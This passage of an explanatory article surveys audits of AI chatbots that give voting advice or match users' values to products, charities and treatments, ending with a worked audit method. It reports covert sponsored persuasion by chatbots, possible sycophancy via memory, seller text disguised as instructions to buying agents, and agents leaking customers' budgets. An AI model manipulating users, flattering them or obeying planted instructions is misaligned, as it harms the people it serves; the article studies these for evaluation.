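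Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. The researchers asked each one in two ways, once offering "neutral" as an answer and once asking only whether the party agreed. The second version makes it hard to report a neutral position correctly. They also counted a reply as neutral when WAHLWEISE found no clear position or refused to answer. And a manifesto may not cover a statement that the party responded to for Wahl-O-Mat.

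But the wording affected the answers far more than this can justify. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, WAHLWEISE reported agreement or neutrality in the first version and disagreement in the second. Fifteen of these were outright reversals. Wahl.Chat also gave different replies on different days. It first said that the Greens would probably oppose abolishing higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and two days later said that no position could be inferred.

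An error rate of 5.5% means that about two of a party's 38 positions are reversed. If a tool used those positions in Wahl-O-Mat's formula, each error would raise or lower the party's score by 2 points out of 76 for a user who agreed or disagreed with the statement. Two errors in the same direction would move the score by 5.3 percentage points, enough to change many top matches.

### A model's opinions and its advice

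Dormuth and colleagues also had three models answer Wahl-O-Mat's statements themselves. On average, the answers agreed 79% with the Greens and about 76% with the Social Democrats and Die Linke, but only 47% with the Christian Democrats and 28% with the AfD. In the Danish study, too, all the models fell in the centre or to the left of it.

The audits don't show the left-leaning advice that one might expect from such models. Gemini recommended the AfD too often, and the Dutch chatbots favoured two parties, one of which was the PVV. In Japan, three of the five models named the governing Liberal Democrats, a conservative party, for 41% to 50% of the profiles that contained no opinion. A questionnaire about a model's own views is therefore a poor substitute for testing its advice.

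### Which models researchers have tested

The audits differ in what they told the model about the voter and in what they counted as a correct answer.

| Audit | Systems tested | Information in the prompt | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormuth and colleagues, February 2025 | Wahl.Chat, WAHLWEISE | A party and a statement | The party's own answer |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | Views typical of one party | Kieskompas and StemWijzer |
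| Miyazaki and Hall, February and March 2026 | Nine model versions from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic | At most one opinion | Other parties with the same position |
| University of Copenhagen, February and March 2026 | Models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen | A candidate's answers | Spread of recommendations over the parties |
| Liberties, April 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini | One party's positions | That party |
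| Atkinson and Saproza, November 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Three opinions and their importance | Formula with expert positions |

None of these audits covers the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations, which are newer and stronger. These models should make fewer factual errors about the parties, especially if they check their sources. It is less clear that they will spread their recommendations more fairly. In Japan, left-leaning opinions raised Communist recommendations by 29 to 60 points in the main experiment's models and by 39 to 60 points in the newer, stronger models tested, so the newer models tested showed no improvement.

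### What a chatbot remembers

A VAA uses only the answers the user has just given. ChatGPT can also draw on earlier conversations, and users rarely know which details affect the reply.

A chatbot can recommend a party even when the user states no political views. *AI knows who you should vote for*, an IO+ article, describes an informal test by the Dutch radio station BNR in which 47 employees asked four chatbots which party to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well. A formula would have had no views to compare with the parties' positions, but ChatGPT named the social-liberal D66 in three-quarters of cases, and Grok usually named the liberal-conservative VVD. Gemini's answers varied, partly with the employee's chat history.

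The Algorithms+Elections Project measured the effect of memory more carefully just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each person's account the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The project then had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rate every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without showing them whether memory was on.

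Asking twice in each setting matters because two answers to the same question differ even when the setting is the same. The difference between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the scale) larger than the difference between two answers without memory. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. A constant political lean in the judges would not explain this shift, because they rated the same user's answers in both settings.

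The average change is small, but some answers changed a lot. When one Democrat in Michigan said they cared most about protecting democracy, the reply scored 0 without memory. With memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

A shift towards the user's party may be reasonable, because someone's earlier conversations may contain real evidence of what they value, and a good adviser would use it. But a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would produce the same shift. The audit measured which side an answer favoured, not how well the candidate fitted the user, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by giving a chatbot identical policy views with different conversation histories. If a history that reveals only party loyalty changed the recommendation, the chatbot would be confirming the user's habit instead of comparing policies.

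### Persuading and matching

Chatbots can change voters' preferences when instructed to. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

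These chatbots argued for one side, whatever the voter believed. A matching tool should move people only towards a party that fits them, and sometimes it should move nobody. A study by Velez, Green and Sevi (2025) is a better guide to chatbots that act as voting advisers. Its main finding is its title: *Chatbot Voting Advice Applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters*.

In the six experiments from 2019, a good match in an ordinary VAA raised the stated likelihood of voting for a party by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is 2.5 to 5 points out of 100. That is close to the shift towards Harris, although the questions were different. A short conversation with a partisan chatbot may therefore have an effect of similar size to a ranked list from a VAA, but the list comes from a formula that others can check for a slant.

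Germann and colleagues followed voters to election day to see whether a British VAA changed their vote. Nobody has yet done the same for a general chatbot's party recommendation.

 The audits above record only what the models answered, so they can't show whether anyone would have voted accordingly.

### Refusing to answer

A company can avoid giving bad voting advice by having its chatbot refuse to give any. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users explicitly asked (Atkinson and Saproza). The AP wants every provider to stop its chatbot from giving voting advice. In the BNR test, Microsoft's Copilot declined to name a party.

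Whether a chatbot refuses to recommend a party depends on how people ask. The Princeton judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 replies to questions about whom to vote for, both with memory turned on. Atkinson and Saproza found that models usually named a party when pressed. The Japanese prompts told the model to put the party's name on the first line. Experiments that push for an answer show which party a model recommends when it names one, but they overstate how often an ordinary user would get a recommendation.

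Refusals can also favour one side. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused to name a party for 21% of the profiles with a right-leaning opinion and 16% of those with a left-leaning one. The rate was 38% for profiles with a right-leaning opinion on foreign workers. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused all the profiles that contained no opinion and no others. This pattern is more defensible. A VAA similarly can't rank the parties for someone who skips every statement.

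Refusing to recommend a party mainly disadvantages people who would not use a VAA instead. In the German study, the predicted gain from following Gemini's advice was 43% larger for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. VAAs have had the most trouble reaching these groups.

A chatbot could send such users to a VAA, or present a VAA's statements to them in conversation and use the published formula to calculate the match. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) suggests that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a form that machines can read and compare. This would address what Hall calls the informational problem, but leave open what he calls the advisory problem of how a system should turn a voter's values into guidance.

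### Voting advice under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. The AP argues that AI systems that give voting advice should meet these requirements.

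It is less clear whether the category covers a general chatbot, because that depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A company that tells users not to seek voting advice can argue that its chatbot has another purpose, even if many people ask for advice anyway. A developer who builds an election tool on someone else's model has a weaker case, but could still argue that the tool informs voters without influencing them. An ordinary VAA probably falls outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

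The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which chatbots must make clear that users are talking to a machine. The high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as elections.

National governments may act separately. After reports of errors in an AI voting aid for the 2026 Dutch municipal elections, a minister told parliament he was examining whether the state can and should help safeguard such tools, according to answers published by 1848, a service that tracks Dutch politics.

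## AI assistants that match stated values to other choices

People also ask AI assistants to recommend headphones, a pension fund, a charity or a medical treatment. Some are chatbots that only give advice, while others are agents that can also carry out tasks, such as buying the product. Like a VAA, the assistant has to find out what the user values, stick to those values and compare the options. Much of the experimental evidence comes from online shopping, where researchers can build a mock shop and control what the assistant sees.

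### Finding out what the user wants

A VAA puts the same statements to everyone, while an assistant can let users describe what they want or ask its own questions. In an early study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches using 388 people and OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants spent up to five minutes answering the model's questions, describing their preferences in writing or labelling examples. GPT-4 then predicted how they would judge new cases, such as whether they would want to read an article or would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in a given situation.

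In most comparisons, the model's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions. The descriptions didn't always match people's later decisions. One participant wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Voting advice applications reduce this problem by asking about concrete proposals.

But a model that chooses the questions also influences which values can affect the recommendation, as editors do when they select statements. It may also choose different questions for each user. Li and colleagues found no sign that the questions changed people's judgements, though with only 20 to 30 people per group they could have missed a modest shift.

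An assistant can also let users check what it has concluded about them. In an experiment described in *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants choose between pairs of options, and a model infers their preferences and puts them into words. Participants can then confirm or correct the inferences. VAA users can likewise review their answers, but someone who has chatted with an assistant may never see what it inferred.

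### Keeping to what the user said

A VAA's formula uses every answer the user gives, but an AI assistant may not use every preference the user states. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a test called PrefEval. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where jazz is an obvious suggestion. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed users' earlier preferences less than 10% of the time.

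The models often failed to use the preference even when they could find it. On questions about restaurants, a one-sentence reminder to consider earlier preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%. But after 300 turns of conversation, the model scored only 5% with the same reminder.

These models are old, and a better record of the user's preferences can help even a weak model. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) reran the test with GPT-4o mini, a small older model. When given the full conversation, the model followed the user's preference in 3.3% of cases. It did so in 60.5% of cases with their own memory system, which puts a short user profile before every request, and in 44.2% with the best competing system.

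Newer models have a different problem. They apply preferences where they don't belong. Someone who dislikes jazz may still want a jazz record as a gift for a friend. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same user preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations correctly in only 4% to 18% of pairs, and used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%.

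In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for ordinary coffee. Claude Opus 5 told them to skip it and visit another shop later.

Under the strict scoring, even slight reliance on the preference in the wrong situation counted as a failure, and the researchers excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which some users might find helpful. The models did better when they only had to choose among four prepared replies, getting both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs. Users also change how they want an assistant to behave, and *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that current memory systems don't reliably keep up.

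### Comparing the options

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed AI agents eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages and randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings. The table shows how three changes affect the chance that an agent chooses a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

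| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |

All three models also favoured products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

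The agents in this experiment had no values to match, because the prompt asked for a product that would suit a typical person. They might rely less on a product's position if they were given clear preferences. But when Allouah and colleagues told them to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and still favoured some positions.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, agents had specific requests to fulfil. Each looked for a restaurant or contractor for its customer and dealt with agents that represented the businesses. The researchers scored each purchase by this formula:

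utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $18 scores 40 × 1 − 18 = 22. A restaurant that charges $12 but lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for scores 40 × 0 − 12 = −12. A VAA would give the second restaurant partial credit for the requirements it meets.

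The agents often didn't compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third. They also made worse purchases when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A VAA's formula scores every party on the list, so a longer list doesn't make it overlook a good match.

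The strongest models showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results, unlike in the mock shop. A bias measured in one setting may be absent in another, so builders need to test their own systems.

### Sellers who write for the assistant

Parties have to answer a VAA's fixed statements, but sellers can describe their products however they like. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the tests, by as much as 23.6 percentage points. Candidates who soften their answers exploit a matching formula in a similar way, but a seller can keep changing the text and checking the effect on sales.

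Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of such wording. They showed a model two comparable products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. To rule out effects of the product or its position, they put the sentence on each product and in each position equally often. The table shows results for headphones with GPT-4o.

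| Sentence | Chosen at equal price (%) | Extra price it offsets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100 | 12.9 |
| Only a few left in stock | 95 | 1.6 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72 | 22.3 |

A claim about sales may be real evidence of quality. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" gives the same information as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", so a buyer gains nothing by paying 22% more for the first wording. The models differed widely. The same change of wording was worth 7.6% with Claude Sonnet but nothing with Llama 3.3 70B. The table also shows why counting choices isn't enough. When prices are equal, the claim about low stock wins more often than the third sentence, but it offsets far less money.

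Some sellers may lie. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the simulated market with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and several small models sent more of their customers' money to the dishonest businesses.

### When the assistant has something to sell

The company that runs the assistant may also profit from a particular choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one to receive. Among people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored title, about the 20% expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles, 61.2% did. Adding a warning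 and "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and only about one in seven noticed any bias. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test for this kind of steering. The operator of a VAA can also favour a party, but outsiders can expose the bias by recalculating the match.

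### What patient decision aids have shown

Patient decision aids help people choose between treatments or decide whether to have a test. Many contain a values clarification exercise, which helps patients work out what matters to them. Researchers have tested these exercises in randomised trials, some of which measured whether the final choice matched the patient's stated values.

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed trials of 43 exercises for clarifying patients' values. In the 11 trials that measured how often patients made choices that conflicted with their stated values, the exercises reduced the share of such choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also slightly reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain people feel about a decision. The effect on how well choices matched values varied by kind of exercise.

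| Exercise | Effect on whether choices fitted stated values |
|---|---|
| Rate what matters, then see which option fits best (decision analysis) | Best results overall, though one trial found no effect |
| Divide a fixed number of points between the features | Better fit in one trial |
| Rate what matters, with no calculation | No change in one trial |
| List pros and cons | No change in two trials |
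| Open discussion | Not among the reported results |

Decision analysis is close to what a VAA does, so its success is encouraging. But the exercise shows patients which option fits their ratings, and the researchers then check whether the choice fits what the patients said mattered. A patient who follows the display will do well on this measure, even if their ratings were careless. Studies of hypothetical decisions also had the strongest influence on the pooled results.

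Open discussion most resembles a conversation with an AI assistant. Witteman and colleagues describe the results of the five trials of open discussion as not strong, but those trials reported on matters such as communication, satisfaction and costs, so they do not show whether talking helps people choose in line with their values.

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise in which people rate sets of features chosen in response to their earlier answers. The exercise improved the fit between people's choices and their values, but they felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. Users of the Dutch VAA chatbots, by contrast, felt better informed but didn't do significantly better on a test. Builders therefore need to measure both how well a tool works and how its users feel.

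### How these choices differ from elections

A VAA compares a known list of parties. Nobody can give an assistant a complete list of charities or funds, so it has to search first. It can't recommend an option it doesn't find, even one that would suit the user well.

Facts and prices also matter more in these choices than in voting advice. The right treatment depends on its success rate, its side effects, and the patient's health and values. An assistant can represent a patient's values perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment because it has a fact wrong. The weight price deserves depends on how much the options differ in price, which is the idea behind swing weights.

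Mistakes in voting are rarely easy to identify, but some mistakes in shopping are, because nobody benefits from paying more for an identical product. When Allouah and colleagues made one of several identical products slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

An assistant may also act on its own recommendation. A VAA user sees the whole ranking before voting, but a shopping agent may accept the first offer before the user sees any others. A user can often return an unwanted product but can't undo a medical operation.

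An assistant that shops for a user can reveal the user's private information to the seller. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers whose spending limits ranged from $50 to $500. Another model read the agent's conversations with the seller's agent and estimated each customer's limit. When the buying agent had a description of the customer but no budget, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the customer would pay. When it had only a secret budget, the estimate rose by $0.21.

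Removing personal details from the conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions and concerns still reflected the kind of customer it represented. A seller can use this information to charge a customer more, whereas a political party has no comparable use for one voter's answers to a VAA.

Users can also ask an assistant why it rejected an option, correct a misunderstanding or raise a concern that no questionnaire covers. This could help with considerations that VAAs leave out, such as trust. But the assistant's explanation may not describe how it made the choice. The book experiment also shows that a conversation can lead people away from what they would otherwise have chosen.

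### A worked audit with ten charities

Suppose a builder wants to test an assistant that recommends charities. The builder writes ten statements, such as "I would rather help people abroad than people nearby" and "I prefer proven programmes to promising experiments", and fixes one user's answers on a scale from −2 to +2. Ten fact sheets of equal length each give one charity's position on the same statements. The charities have invented names so fame can't affect the result.

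The builder first asks for a recommendation 20 times, with the same prompt and the charities in the same order. The most frequent answer, charity A, is the baseline top match. The builder then does four more sets of 20 runs:

- **Run:** nothing changes, to show how much the answers vary by chance.
- **Wording:** four rewordings of the request get five runs each.
- **Order:** each charity comes first in two runs, and the rest of the list is shuffled.
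- **Scale:** the answers from −2 to +2 become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, which keeps all the information.

These checks resemble the protocol in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which shuffles the order, rewords the prompt, replaces names with random labels and repeats each comparison.

The same-top-match rate is normally a share of users, but with a single profile the builder can calculate it as the share of runs in which charity A is still the top match. The results in this table are invented.

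| What changed | Runs naming charity A | Same-top-match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run only | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Wording | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| Order | 9 of 20 | 45 |
| Scale | 12 of 20 | 60 |

The builder should compare the other rates with 80%, not 100%. The rewordings lowered the count by only one run, which means little. The rate fell 35 points when the order changed, about 2.5 times the standard error of that difference (√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.14), so chance is an unlikely explanation. It fell 20 points when the scale changed, only 1.4 times the standard error. With 100 runs in each set, the same 20-point drop would be more than three times its standard error.

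Because the figure for order is low, the builder should check which charities won instead. If most were first on the list, the assistant is favouring whatever it reads first. If charity A was also first in the baseline, the 80% may be misleading too. An assistant that always named the first charity would score 100% on run, wording and scale, but only 10% on order. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like this, choosing the first option in about 97% of trials. The builder could have the assistant assess each charity separately and leave the comparison to a fixed formula.

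A low rate may also mean that two charities fit almost equally well. To check, the builder can calculate each charity's city-block distance from the user. If the distances are 9 and 10, either charity is a reasonable recommendation, and the assistant should mention both. If the distances are 6 and 14, switching between the charities is a fault. The builder can repeat the audit with a few hundred profiles to find the share of users whose top match changes.

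For the self-match test, the builder turns each charity's own answers into a user profile and runs each of the ten profiles ten times in shuffled order. No two charities may have identical answers. All the charities must have the same costs and results, because otherwise the assistant could have a good reason to prefer a more effective charity to the one that fits best. Guessing would pick the right charity in about 10 of the 100 runs.

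If the assistant is right 72 times, it may be making occasional mistakes with every charity, or it may be right nine times out of ten for eight charities and never for the other two. The Dutch chatbot audit found the second pattern with several parties. If the assistant always gets the same two charities wrong, the builder should look for what they have in common. If the score is low for every charity, the assistant is probably not using the profile properly, and putting a short list of the user's answers just before the request may help.

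The builder can then repeat the test with the charities' real names. If the score falls, the assistant is relying on what it already associates with those names.

A last check varies the facts about a charity, which the self-match test holds constant. The builder copies one charity's fact sheet, changes the name and lowers the cost per person helped, keeping the results the same. Whatever the user's values, the assistant should never recommend the original over the copy.
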